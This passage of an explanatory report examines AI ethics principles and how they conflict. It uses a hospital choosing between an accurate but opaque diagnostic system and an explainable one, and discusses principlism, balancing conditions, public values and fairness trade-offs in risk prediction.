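# AI ethics principles, concrete trade-offs and the use of public values

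## What AI ethics principles and public values are

An AI ethics principle is a general statement of a value that AI should respect, such as fairness or privacy. Governments, companies and professional bodies have published many lists of these principles since 2017. The lists largely overlap, and they usually include no rule for when two principles conflict.

A hospital might have to choose between two software systems that help diagnose patients. One is more accurate but gives no reasons for its results. The other makes more mistakes, but a doctor can see which findings led to a diagnosis and tell the patient. The hospital's ethics code requires both accuracy and transparency, but the hospital can afford only one system. The code does not specify whether it is worse to leave some patients with a diagnosis that nobody can explain or to give some patients a wrong diagnosis that the more accurate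 system would have avoided.

Real codes leave hospitals in much the same position. The US National Academy of Medicine's *An Artificial Intelligence Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine* (2025) sets out ten principles. "Effective" means that an application has been shown to achieve the intended improvement in health. "Transparent" means that people can get open and understandable information about a system's components, performance and outcomes. A hospital could satisfy the literal wording by publishing error rates, without explaining any single diagnosis. The UK government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* (2025) is more demanding, because its definition of transparency includes explaining how a system arrived at an individual decision. A House of Lords committee went further in 2018, proposing that nobody should deploy AI with a substantial impact on a person's life unless the system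 can give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, 2019). Although all three texts commit to transparency, the more accurate system could meet the American definition, would be hard to reconcile with the UK government's and would fail the Lords' test.

### How the lists multiplied

Whittlestone and colleagues date the spread of principles to 2017. That year, a conference at Asilomar in California produced a set that several thousand AI researchers and others signed, and the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, issued seven principles on algorithmic transparency and accountability. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence published guidelines in February, the Montreal Declaration followed in November, and the engineers' association IEEE published its own guidelines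 in December. The Partnership on AI, the House of Lords committee and Google added theirs in 2018.

*Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019), a review of AI ethics guidelines from around the world, covers 84 documents, 88% of them from after 2016. Private companies wrote 19 and government agencies 18. Twenty came from the United States and 14 from the United Kingdom, while no African or South American country was represented except through international bodies. The researchers coded the text of each document and grouped the codes under eleven principles.

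| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the terms that Jobin and colleagues grouped under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, interpretability, communication, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | equality, non-discrimination, diversity, redress |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | safety, security, prevention of harm |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability, acting with integrity |
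| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |
| Beneficence | 41 | well-being, peace, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice, self-determination |
| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but the top five each appeared in more than half. How many principles reviewers find depends partly on how they group the terms. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) has a table of such reviews, in which Zeng and colleagues (2018) found ten points of convergence in 27 documents and Hagendorff (2020) found three (accountability, privacy and fairness) in 22. The lists share a vocabulary, but the exact number of shared principles means little.

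Documents that named the same principle also differed in what they meant by it. Jobin and colleagues report that, under transparency, some documents called for developers to disclose source code, while others called for them to disclose how they use data, a system's limitations or who had invested in it. The same review found conflicts between the measures that different documents proposed. For example, larger and more diverse datasets may help remove bias, but collecting them is hard to reconcile with giving individuals more control over their data. It remained unclear which principles should take priority and how to resolve conflicts between them.

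Much of the vocabulary is older than AI ethics. Well before 2017, medical ethics used four principles: autonomy (respecting people's own choices), beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Cowls and Floridi (2018), cited by Whittlestone and colleagues, suggested that many of the AI lists reduce to these four plus "explicability", which covers both whether people can understand a system and whether someone answers for it. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) notes that an expert group appointed by the European Commission settled on respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability, which is the medical list with explicability in place of beneficence.

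The likeness matters because medical ethics has a method for applying its principles as well as a list of them. Principlism, the approach that reasons from the four principles, requires people to specify them (state what a principle demands, of whom and in what circumstances) and balance them (decide which weighs more in a given case, and give reasons). AI ethics has borrowed the principles for its lists, but whether it can also borrow the method is disputed.

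### Principles in official texts of 2025 and 2026

Official bodies continue to publish lists of AI ethics principles, and some lists have grown. The British framework for public servants used to have three principles: fairness, accountability and transparency. In December 2025 the government added privacy, safety, societal impact and environmental sustainability, according to its announcement, *Building trust in data and AI* (2025). The Ministry of Justice had launched its own framework in June for AI in the criminal justice system. The ministry's *Principles to Practice* (2025) lists explainable automated decisions among the hard problems in that field.

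Unlike many earlier lists, the UK government's new text has a short section headed "Trade-offs", which acknowledges that principles may be in tension. It advises teams to engage with affected communities, consult legal and human rights frameworks, consider what is proportionate and necessary, deliberate inclusively, and monitor the results. This advice covers how to reach a decision and does not rank the principles. The framework also addresses the hospital's problem, warning that developers using some forms of machine learning may be unable to provide explanations at all, or may have to accept worse performance to get them. Teams should therefore work out how much explainability a project needs before they choose a technique, and the need may be greater in areas such as social care and criminal justice.

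South Korea's national AI ethics principles, announced on 24 August 2026, comprise three core values (human dignity, the common good and the sustainability of humanity) and seven principles, none of them binding. Lee (2026), in *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*, quotes an industry official who described them as "things that we obviously need to do anyway". The government plans to follow them with case-based guidance and sector-specific checklists. Outsiders had some influence on the wording. The May 2026 draft had no separate principle of accountability, and the science ministry added one after receiving 116 written comments, as Choi Hyo-kyung (2026) reported for the Korean news site iNews24.

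The newest list dates from 4 December 2026. King Charles had gathered AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that runs discussions on international affairs, then developed ten principles in confidential talks. Participants came from companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, as well as from government, universities and charities. Constantin's *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that the principles include making AI safe, honest and transparent by design and sharing its benefits and burdens fairly. According to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), they are meant to frame the values and limits against which people might judge their choices when AI presents new dilemmas, not to prescribe a regulatory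 system.

Most frameworks for governing AI in health care include ethical principles, but few give organisations enough practical guidance. Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, reviewed 19 frameworks and found ethical principles or values in 17 of them. They also rated each framework on whether an organisation could put it into effect, considering factors such as feasibility, barriers and resources. Seventeen of the 19 scored three or less out of seven. These low scores are more telling than they would be for a list of values, because governance frameworks are meant to supply the practical detail that statements of ethics leave out.

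### Tensions and strict trade-offs

A principle is a general statement of a value that applies across many uses. Under the UK government's privacy principle, for example, an organisation should respect personal data and use it only for intended purposes with an appropriate legal basis. The same wording applies to a benefits office and a cancer clinic.

A tension is any conflict between two values or goals where getting more of one seems to require giving up some of the other. The term comes from Whittlestone and colleagues, who include conflicts that may turn out to be only apparent. In an example from the British framework, a team that wants to check whether a system treats ethnic groups equally may need to know the ethnicity of the people in its data, but collecting that information intrudes on their privacy.

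A strict trade-off is a tension between values that no available technical or institutional change can remove, so one value must take priority. Whittlestone and colleagues give the example of deciding how much risk to privacy is acceptable for the sake of better public health. Suppose a health agency has removed names from its records, restricted access to them and trained its staff, and can reduce the remaining risk of a leak only by holding fewer records. Somebody then has to decide whether the benefit to public health is worth the remaining risk.

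It is often hard to tell which kind of conflict one is facing. A good deal of technical research has gone into models that are both more accurate and easier to explain, and no one has shown that every accurate diagnostic system must be opaque. But the hospital has to choose between the products on sale this year. Whittlestone and colleagues make the general point that a tension research might one day resolve still forces a trade-off on anyone who wants to use the technology now. The hospital could wait, but patients whom either system would have helped would then go without that help. Participants at a World Health Organization forum thought that ethical practice in health systems sometimes requires a willingness to delay or reject an AI tool, according to UNRIC's *Progress on AI in health should be determined by strength of governance*, a United Nations summary of the forum's report.

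### Two senses of "public values"

If an ethics code does not settle the hospital's choice, one suggestion is to consult public values. The term "public values" has two meanings, and an argument that works for one may not work for the other.

Public values in the first sense, which this report calls consensus public values, are beliefs that nearly everyone in a political community endorses. The policy scholar Barry Bozeman defined them as widely shared beliefs about the rights and benefits citizens should or should not have, the obligations they owe to society, the state and one another, and the principles on which governments and policies should rest. Nelson (2026), in *What Do We Want From AI?*, an essay in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, finds such values in constitutions, major laws and court decisions, and proposes them as a basis for AI policy. He also reports a survey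 by Bozeman of more than 2,000 US citizens, in which over 90% supported freedom of speech and religion, physical liberty, gender equality, equal access to civil rights, and physical safety and security. Over 80% supported access to health care, economic opportunity, privacy and the protection of minority interests.

These figures are high for a polarised country, but they measure each value separately. Privacy and access to health care both passed 80%, and a hospital that wants to train a diagnostic system on its patients' records may have to give up some of one for the other. The survey results don't show how much of one people would give up for the other. Consensus public values have a firmer claim to represent the community than an expert committee's list, but they are about as general as the principles, and Nelson accepts that people disagree about what they mean in particular contexts.

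In the second sense, public values are the trade-offs that members of the public say should be made in a case described to them. This report calls them elicited trade-off judgements. A researcher might describe the hospital's two systems, state how often each one errs, and ask which the hospital should buy. One method is a choice experiment, a survey in which people repeatedly choose between options that differ in several features, so that the researcher can estimate how much weight they give each feature. Another is a citizens' jury, in which a small group chosen to reflect the population hears evidence and deliberates for days before answering. These judgements bear directly on the hospital's choice, but they don't require consensus, and a population that splits 55 to 45 has still given its judgements. They may also shift with the wording of the case or with what people learn about it,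 whereas consensus values, in Nelson's account, change slowly.

Both senses differ from consumer preference, which is what people want for themselves as users or buyers. Someone might happily use a phone app that identifies a rash without giving reasons, and still think that a public hospital owes its patients an explanation. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), a study of which principles users prefer, notes that the organisations that build modern AI systems have commercial interests and may lack the motivation to follow voluntary guidelines about what is right or good. A company has an obvious reason to find out what its users want from a product, but that is a different question from how a hospital or a court should treat everyone who comes before it.

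Expert opinion is also distinct from public values. Specialists can establish how often each system errs and on which patients, and ethicists can test the arguments for preferring one system to the other. Committees of experts also wrote many of the lists of principles. But a radiologist who thinks that accuracy matters more than explanation has made a value judgement, which may be a good one even if the public doesn't share it. The public's judgement can also be poor, since a majority can be badly informed about what a system does.

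### Three positions and four questions

There are three main positions on what the hospital should do with its code. The first is that people can decide such cases by specifying and balancing the principles. The second is that the principles leave the decision open, because people who agree on the words can still disagree about what they require and how much each principle should count. The third is that the public's values should help settle what the principles leave open. A person can combine parts of these positions. A principlist might well want to hear from patients before balancing accuracy against transparency, and the British framework recommends something similar.

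The positions differ on four questions. The first is whether people's support for a principle predicts how they judge a case. If people who endorse transparency would also choose the system that gives reasons, then agreement on principles is worth more than its critics allow. The second is whether a survey, a choice experiment and a citizens' jury would give the hospital the same answer. If not, whoever picks the method has some control over the result. The third is whether, when people disagree, the hospital should follow the majority, look for a compromise or let each patient choose. The fourth and hardest is whether a public preference can justify a decision at all, or is only evidence of what people would like the hospital to do.

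## The case that principles can decide hard cases

Defenders of principlism claim that people can start from a list of principles and work in a disciplined way to a decision they can defend, though they agree that the list alone doesn't settle the hospital's decision. The philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress developed the best-known version of this method in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook first published in 1979. The method relies on specification and balancing, and both depend on a particular idea of what a principle is.

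### Principles that can give way

Beauchamp, in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics* (1994), describes principles as firm obligations that a person may set aside only when another obligation overrides them. They are stronger than rules of thumb but weaker than absolute requirements. The idea goes back to the British philosopher W.D. Ross. Furlan explains in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* (2024) that Ross's duties always count for or against an act, even when another duty outweighs them. So a hospital that buys the opaque system for its accuracy still owes its patients some explanation.

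A simpler way to handle conflicts would be to rank the principles once and for all. Furlan mentions several philosophers who did this, including Tristram Engelhardt, who put autonomy above beneficence. Under a strict ranking, the hospital would have to satisfy the first principle completely before it considered the second. If autonomy came first and explanation fell under it, the hospital would have to buy the explainable system, no matter how many more patients that system misdiagnosed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theory and Bioethics* points out that Beauchamp and Childress give their four principles no fixed order.

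Beauchamp accepts that principles leave room for judgement, because nobody could write guidelines that anticipate every conflict. He lists five ways of resolving a conflict: appealing to a further principle, following a procedure, deferring to an authority, balancing the principles, or making them more specific.

### Specification

The early editions of the textbook relied on balancing. The philosopher Henry Richardson objected that when people balance by intuition, the result is arbitrary. In *Specifying norms as a way to resolve concrete ethical problems* (1990), he proposed specification, which means making the norms themselves more precise. Beauchamp and Childress later adopted specification and kept balancing for the conflicts that remain.

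Two norms conflict in a case when nobody can comply with both. Specification adds detail to one or both norms until a person can comply with both. This removes the conflict, so neither norm has to outweigh the other.

Beauchamp's example is a doctor who also does research. As a researcher, the doctor has a duty to produce knowledge that will help future patients, and as a clinician, a duty to do what is best for present ones. One specification forbids doctors from using their own patients in their research, but sometimes everyone is better off if the same doctor fills both roles. Beauchamp therefore offers a second version, which lets a doctor take on both roles for the same patient only after fully disclosing the dual role and any conflict of interest. The second version adds a new duty of disclosure, and neither version ranks research against care.

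The hospital could do the same by specifying transparency as a duty to tell patients that software contributed to their diagnosis, how often it errs, and how to get a second opinion. The hospital can meet that duty with the opaque system, so transparency no longer conflicts with accuracy. But it might instead specify accuracy as doing at least as well as its own specialists, and transparency as being able to tell each patient which findings led to the diagnosis. If the explainable system matches the specialists, the conflict also disappears, but the hospital buys that system instead.

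Specification is therefore only as good as the reasons for choosing one version over another. To choose, Beauchamp relies on reflective equilibrium, a method he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls. People start from the moral judgements they are most confident in, then adjust principles and judgements until they fit together. A specification is justified if it makes the norms people already accept support one another better.

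This test helps somewhat in the hospital's case. Doctors already prescribe some drugs without anyone fully understanding why they work, as long as trials show that they do, which favours the first version. But a patient can expect a surgeon to give reasons for recommending a major operation, which favours the second. A rule better than either would fit both practices by accepting published error rates where a further test will check the diagnosis, and requiring reasons where the result leads straight to irreversible treatment. Beauchamp concedes that there are "tangled problems" about how best to specify a principle and how to justify the result.

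### Six conditions on balancing

Suppose specification has gone as far as it can and the hospital still has to choose. In a trial on 1,000 patients with the disease, the opaque system missed 47 and the explainable one missed 75. The hospital now has to balance the principles, and Beauchamp and Childress set conditions on how it may do so. Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024) summarise six of these conditions in *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI*.

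1. **There is a stronger justification for the value that takes priority.** The hospital needs a reason that bears on the case, such as the 28 extra patients whose disease the explainable system would miss. This excludes a purchase that nobody has justified. It doesn't settle how 28 missed diagnoses compare with 1,000 patients who get no reasons for theirs.

2. **Overriding the other value has a realistic chance of achieving its purpose.** If the trial took place elsewhere, on different scanners, the opaque system's advantage may vanish locally, and then there is no case for it. The same test applies in the other direction. If doctors never look at the findings that the explainable system displays, the hospital would be giving up accuracy for nothing.

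3. **No morally preferable alternative exists.** The hospital has to look beyond the two products. It might buy the opaque system and have a specialist examine every patient it flags and supply reasons. If that keeps most of the accuracy, buying the opaque system without this step is out. If the hospital has too few specialists, the alternative isn't really available. Whether to wait for a better product remains a matter of judgement.

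4. **The hospital infringes the other value as little as its purpose allows.** This excludes using the opaque system for every diagnosis when it is more accurate only for some. It also excludes keeping quiet about the software, since the hospital can publish error rates without losing any accuracy.

5. **The hospital minimises the bad effects of the choice.** Patients will find it hard to challenge a result that comes without reasons, so the opaque system needs an easy route to a second opinion. The explainable system will miss more cases, so it needs repeat tests for patients whose symptoms persist. The condition excludes buying either system without such safeguards.

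6. **The hospital treats everyone affected impartially.** It may not reserve explanations for patients who pay or complain, and it has to know how often each system errs for different groups. People can still disagree about what impartiality requires when a system serves one group better than another.

The hospital can still choose either the opaque system with disclosure and second opinions or the explainable system with repeat tests. The conditions provide much more guidance than the bare ethics code did. They exclude careless versions of both systems and turn several ethical disputes into questions the hospital can investigate, such as whether the accuracy advantage holds locally.

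### Whether the medical principles fit AI

The method comes from medicine, so it matters whether the four medical principles cover the problems that AI raises. Gorelik, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics of AI in healthcare*, screened 10,107 abstracts and analysed 227 papers that discussed what health AI means ethically for patients. They identified 29 issues, most often privacy (107 papers), transparency (93) and bias (80), and every issue fitted under at least one of the four principles. Similar numbers of papers addressed each principle, from 130 for autonomy to 148 for non-maleficence.

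The researchers used the four principles as their starting categories, so a good fit was likely. A comparison with general lists of responsible AI principles is more informative. Two themes in the papers, the doctor-patient relationship and the place of empathy and dignity in care, had no counterpart in those lists but fitted under beneficence.

Principles can cover a case without settling which of them should prevail. Gorelik and colleagues place accuracy under beneficence and transparency under autonomy, so on their scheme the hospital faces a conflict between two of the four principles. For such conflicts they suggest the rule of double effect, an old test for acts that have both good and harmful effects. Applying it means considering the nature of the act, the intention behind it, whether the harm is a means to the good or only a side effect, and whether the good is proportionate to the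 harm.

The opaque system passes the first three parts easily. Buying diagnostic software isn't wrong in itself, the hospital doesn't aim to keep patients uninformed, and their ignorance isn't what makes the diagnoses accurate. For the fourth part, the hospital has to decide whether better diagnoses are worth the loss of explanation, which is the question it started with.

### Five approaches to a trade-off

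Principlism is the last of five approaches that Sanderson and colleagues compare, ranging from rudimentary to complex. The crudest is to pick one dominant value, perhaps because it is cheapest to implement or because users prefer it. A hospital could do this quickly by declaring that accuracy comes first, but it would not have assessed the risks and benefits or left room for compromise. The researchers associate this approach with "ethics washing", in which an organisation makes a minimal effort for the sake of appearances.

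Risk reduction takes more work. A team identifies something that could go wrong, estimates how likely and how harmful it would be, and decides how far to infringe a value to prevent it. The team then adds safeguards to repair the damage to that value. A bank that wants to keep impostors out of customers' accounts might collect images of their faces, which intrudes on privacy, and then protect the images with extra security. The team may lack the expertise to estimate risks reliably, and sometimes no safeguard is good enough. Teams that use this approach also consider ethics late, when much of the design is already fixed.

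A third approach, from requirements engineering (the branch of software engineering that works out what a system has to do), starts earlier, before anyone builds anything. The team compares the options by drawing a diagram that links each possible model and type of data to the values it helps or harms. In an illustrative example for the same kind of bank system, a deep neural network is 5% more accurate than an older kind of model but harder to explain. Adding face data to voice data raises accuracy by 10% but reduces privacy. The diagram can become unwieldy with many models, data types and values. It also doesn't settle how much privacy to give up for a 10% gain in accuracy.

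Quantitative ranking does put a figure on such things. The team scores each option on each value, multiplies the scores by weights that add up to one, and sums the results. Suppose the hospital gives the opaque system 0.9 for accuracy and 0.2 for explainability, and the explainable system 0.7 and 0.8. If *w* is the weight on accuracy, the totals are:

- Opaque system: 0.9*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*)
- Explainable system: 0.7*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*)

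The totals are equal when *w* is 0.75. A committee that sets the weight at 0.7 should buy the explainable system, and one that sets it at 0.8 should buy the opaque one. The arithmetic shows that the committees disagree about the weight, but it doesn't determine which weight is right. Sanderson and colleagues add that some values, such as equality, are hard to express as a number.

A team using principlism has to specify its principles, meet the six conditions, and give reasons, rather than weights as in ranking, for the priority it chooses, often by appealing to an ethical theory. The process takes time and some skill in moral argument, and the result depends on the developers' own judgement. Sanderson and colleagues also accept Mittelstadt's point that AI development lacks the common goals and professional accountability that help principles work in medicine.

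They conclude that no single approach suits every organisation and recommend combining them. A team would look for tensions before design begins, weigh the values in context, then record its decision and reasons. It could also record how it met each of the six conditions, which would give a regulator or a patient specific claims to challenge.

### Principles as a constitution

Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics as a service*, reply to the complaint that AI principles are too vague by comparing them to a constitution. A constitution can't be used directly to regulate medical appliances, but nobody criticises it for that, because a legislature passes more specific laws under it. On this view, the people who wrote the AI principles did their job, but the legislation is still missing.

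Software tools and checklists can't fill that gap by themselves. Morley and colleagues judge that almost all existing ones are either so flexible that a company can choose whichever suits it, or so strict that they ignore context. Many can detect bias in a dataset but offer little help in correcting it. Morley and colleagues propose dividing the work between an independent board and the company. The board would write the ethical code in discussion with the people affected, approve a set of tools and audit the company. The company's staff would define what each principle means for their product, choose from the approved tools and publish the reasons for their decisions. The proposal is called "ethics as a service", after cloud computing services in which a provider supplies a platform and customers build their own software on it.

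In 2021 this design had little evidence behind it. Morley and colleagues said nobody yet knew whether it worked in practice. Digital Catapult, a British technology centre, was trying out part of it, and several of the researchers had worked for the centre or chaired its ethics board.

The analogy also has a weak point. A constitution and the legislature and courts that give it detail all get their authority from a recognised political process. A company's AI code has no such process behind it, and an ethics board has only the authority the company grants it.

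### From principles to requirements in defence

The most detailed proposal for the missing legislation concerns military AI, where official guidance exists but leaves much undecided. In *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024) examined two American guides and an Australian one. The US Department of Defense's plan for responsible AI offers no specific help when principles conflict. Its Defense Innovation Unit gives project teams questions, such as whether they have clearly defined their tasks, but no criteria for a good answer. This leaves the difficult decisions to engineers and officers with no training in ethics. Writing better guidance also involves value choices. For example, Blanchard and colleagues expect an organisation that measures compliance only with numbers to get superficial compliance.

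The same three researchers, Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024), set out their own method in *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices*, which the UK Ministry of Defence sponsored. An independent board that includes experts, defence institutions, technology suppliers and representatives of civil society carries out the method in three steps.

First, it divides the life of an AI system into stages, from procurement to retirement, and notes who is accountable at each stage and what could go wrong. Second, it identifies what each principle is meant to protect and turns that into requirements a project must meet before it moves to the next stage. For example, one of the ministry's principles is that people affected by military AI deserve respect, and that their well-being should have priority while taking account of military necessity. Based on this principle, the board might require an analysis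 of ethical risks, a plan to reduce them, and evidence that the supplier shares information when asked, all before procurement ends. These requirements are hypothetical, since no such board had produced them.

The third step is balancing, for which Taddeo and colleagues borrow an idea from the constitutional theorist Robert Alexy. The board states the conditions under which each of two principles prevails over the other, rather than ranking them in general. It can also set tolerance thresholds, which define how strictly a project must meet a requirement. For example, when a supplier discloses little about its system, it is hard to determine who is responsible for a failure. The consequences are far worse in a weapon than in a support system, so the board would allow much less leeway for the weapon.

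The hospital's earlier rule has this form. It accepted error rates where a further test follows, and it required reasons before irreversible treatment. Once a board has adopted such a rule, decisions become more consistent, because the next team with a similar case doesn't have to repeat the balancing and should reach the same answer. But someone on the board still had to decide where to draw the line. Taddeo and colleagues rely on the board's independence, mixed membership and commitment to reaching agreement through discussion to make that decision fair.

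### Two careful teams

Sanderson and colleagues say that two teams could follow the method faithfully and still buy different systems, which is a hard test for the defenders' position. One team might justify its priority by the total benefit to everyone affected, and the other by the benefit to the worst off, a rule known as maximin.

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 patients in the hospital's trial had a second chronic illness. The explainable system did better for them because doctors could see when it had mistaken a sign of the second illness for something else.

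| Patients in the trial | Missed by the opaque system | Missed by the explainable system |
|---|---|---|
| 900 with one illness | 27 (3%) | 63 (7%) |
| 100 with two illnesses | 20 (20%) | 12 (12%) |
| All 1,000 | 47 | 75 |

The first team buys the opaque system because it misses 28 fewer patients overall. The second buys the explainable one because it reduces the risk for the group in most danger. Both teams have checked the results locally, looked for alternatives and added safeguards. The hospital can't treat the two groups separately, since it can afford only one system and has too few specialists to examine the 100 patients without software. Both teams also meet the impartiality condition, since the first counts every patient equally and the second gives special attention to those with most to lose, whoever they are.

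One response is that the method needs a deeper theory. Shea (2020), in *Principlism's Balancing Act*, argues that specification and balancing both involve appeals to what is good or bad for people, and that principlism lacks an account of this. Such an account might help the hospital decide, for instance, whether understanding one's diagnosis is valuable in itself or only as a way to catch mistakes. But Beauchamp draws the four principles from a common morality that he thinks all reasonable people share, whatever theory they hold. A hospital that adopted one theory of well-being would lose the agreement of doctors and patients who reject it.

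Beauchamp doesn't promise a single right answer. He rejects the demand for one unified ethical theory, and holds that a judgement isn't arbitrary as long as it stays within what the principles require. By that standard both teams have acted well, and neither decision is unprincipled. But the hospital still has to sign one contract. A principlist can turn to the procedures and authorities on Beauchamp's list, and use the principles to help decide whether the hospital's board, a regulator or a vote among patients should settle the choice between the two acceptable options.

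## The case that principles leave trade-offs undecided

The hospital's two teams shared a list of principles and a careful method, and they still bought different systems. Critics of AI ethics principles think this is the usual result. In their view, the reasons that decide a case come from outside the principles, so agreeing on a list does little to support the decisions people later make in its name.

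Whittlestone and colleagues identify three reasons a principle may not help someone decide what to do. People may interpret its terms differently, it may be too general to guide action, or it may conflict with another principle. Defining the terms can fix the first problem and writing more detailed rules can fix the second, but clear, detailed rules can still conflict.

### Terms that people read differently

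The complaint about ambiguous terms is older than AI ethics. In *A Critique of Principlism* (1990), the philosophers Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert objected that the principle of justice doesn't specify what is just, so each person has to decide. They also thought principles often hide moral disagreements that people would do better to state openly.

Suppose two patients need the last intensive care bed. One doctor thinks justice means giving it to the patient more likely to survive, and another thinks it should go to the one who has waited longer. Both accept the principle of justice, but it gives neither a reason to change their mind.

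Beauchamp and Childress have generally responded to critics by building the criticism into their own method, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, while Gert kept his moral system separate from theirs. Specification partly answers the objection, because a hospital that specifies justice gets a usable rule for allocating its beds. But the hospital could specify justice as giving a bed to the patient more likely to survive or to the one who has waited longer, and the principle of justice doesn't determine which rule is better.

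The same thing happens with fairness in AI. For *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2023), Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, between February and April 2021. All of them had received the same summary of the Australian government's eight AI principles. One interviewee took fairness to mean training a model on diverse data. Another mentioned removing identifying information, and said the people who bear a system's burdens should get its benefits. A third thought that a system for loan applications should treat every population the same way, but that medical researchers often had to exclude some groups at first to find a clear signal. These readings can conflict, since a team that has deleted ethnicity from its records will struggle to check whether its data are diverse.

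The House of Lords rule has a similar weakness, since it requires a "full and satisfactory explanation" without specifying who must be satisfied. Datta, Nissani and colleagues (2022) point out in *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* that one could explain a neural network by reporting all of its weights, the numbers that determine its output. That explanation would be full but useless to a patient.

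### Principles that are too general

Every set of principles that Whittlestone and colleagues looked at included a commitment to using AI for social good or the benefit of humanity. They think most people can agree to such phrases because the phrases commit them to so little. A company can claim to benefit humanity whether it sells opaque diagnostic software or refuses to sell any until it can explain the results.

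Their example of a principle that does guide action is the pledge by some companies not to develop technology for autonomous weapons. Outsiders can check whether a company has kept it. But the pledge covers only one sector, and many people reject it. Principles tend to lose some support as they become more specific.

Specification faces a serious problem. Mittelstadt argues that wide agreement on a principle doesn't extend to the detailed requirements derived from it, so each step from principle to requirement needs its own justification. For example, a hospital might adopt a rule that publishing error rates provides enough transparency when a further test follows. It can't cite the many guidelines that endorse transparency as support for that rule.

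Morley and colleagues' comparison with a constitution suggests that legislatures could help, because they have the authority to add the missing detail. But countries that apply the same law can still have different rules. *You Can't Have AI Both Ways* (Bak, Madai and colleagues, 2022) compared Finland and Germany, which both apply the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Finland didn't require consent to include personal data in national health registries, and relied on a permit authority and security procedures to control access. In Germany, researchers usually needed either the patient's consent or fully anonymous data. German law allowed some research without consent, but researchers seemed to rarely use the exemption, and interviews in Bavaria found that institutions interpreted the law differently.

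Bak and colleagues trace such disagreements to different views on how to balance people's control over their own information against solidarity with other patients. Both countries arrived at working arrangements, which supports Morley and colleagues' point. However, the regulation left much of the balance undecided, and national politics and institutional habit determined the rest.

### Principles that conflict

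The House of Lords rule is specific enough to forbid some systems outright, but this brings it into conflict with the aim of helping patients. Whittlestone and colleagues imagine an unexplained algorithm so beneficial and so reliably accurate that all its users agree it is worth having. The rule would still forbid it, protecting an interest the users had chosen to give up. A defender of the rule could reply that people who accept an unexplained system in advance may feel differently once it has misdiagnosed them and they cannot challenge the result. Both arguments are reasonable, and neither follows from a principle of explainability or of beneficence.

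Whittlestone and colleagues expect four tensions to be especially important:

- **Better services against privacy and autonomy.** Health care, education and social care can improve by using large amounts of personal data, which makes it harder to protect privacy and obtain meaningful consent.
- **Accurate prediction against fair and equal treatment.** A tool that helps probation officers estimate the risk of reoffending may be more accurate overall but discriminate against groups with little representative data.
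- **Personalisation against solidarity and citizenship.** Tailored messages and services help people find what they want, but dividing the public so finely may weaken people's sense of being citizens together.
- **Convenience against self-actualisation and dignity.** Automation saves time on dull tasks, and it may also wear away skills and practices that people value.

Whittlestone and colleagues illustrate the conflict over data with a real case, a project between Google DeepMind and the Royal Free, a London hospital trust. Powles and Hodson (2017) had studied the project in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*. The trust gave DeepMind the personal data of around 1.6 million patients to test a system for detecting acute kidney injury. The product, an app called Streams that alerts doctors and nurses, relied on a fixed algorithm that National Health Service doctors had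 developed, as Fortune (2019) reported. It used no AI, although Whittlestone and colleagues describe the goal as using AI to improve early diagnosis. The case is therefore about sharing hospital records, whether or not AI is involved. It still illustrates the tension, because someone who accepts both privacy and better care as principles can't work out from them how many records the trust should have handed over.

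### A conflict inside a single principle

A principle can also conflict with itself. Fairness is the clearest example, because the conflict is a matter of arithmetic.

Suppose a court uses a tool to predict which defendants will reoffend, and judges detain the people it flags. Groups A and B each contain 1,000 defendants. In group A, 500 would reoffend, a base rate of 50%. In group B, 200 would, a base rate of 20%. In each group, the tool flags 80% of the people who would reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags would reoffend. By both measures, it treats the groups alike.

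| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Would reoffend, and flagged | 400 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| All people flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Would not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Would not reoffend, but flagged | 100 (20%) | 40 (5%) |

The 400 correct flags in group A are 80% of the flags there, so the tool flags 500 people in that group, 100 of them wrongly. The same calculation gives 40 wrong flags in group B. But group A has only 500 people who wouldn't reoffend, while group B has 800. A person in group A who wouldn't reoffend is therefore four times as likely to lose their liberty as someone in group B who wouldn't.

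Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relation:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the base rate. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses.

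The formula comes from counting people. Out of *N* defendants, *Np* would reoffend, and the tool flags *Np*(1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, which is a quarter of a wrong flag when PPV is 80%. Multiplying these gives the number of false alarms. Dividing by the *N*(1 − *p*) people who wouldn't reoffend gives the rate. For the two groups:

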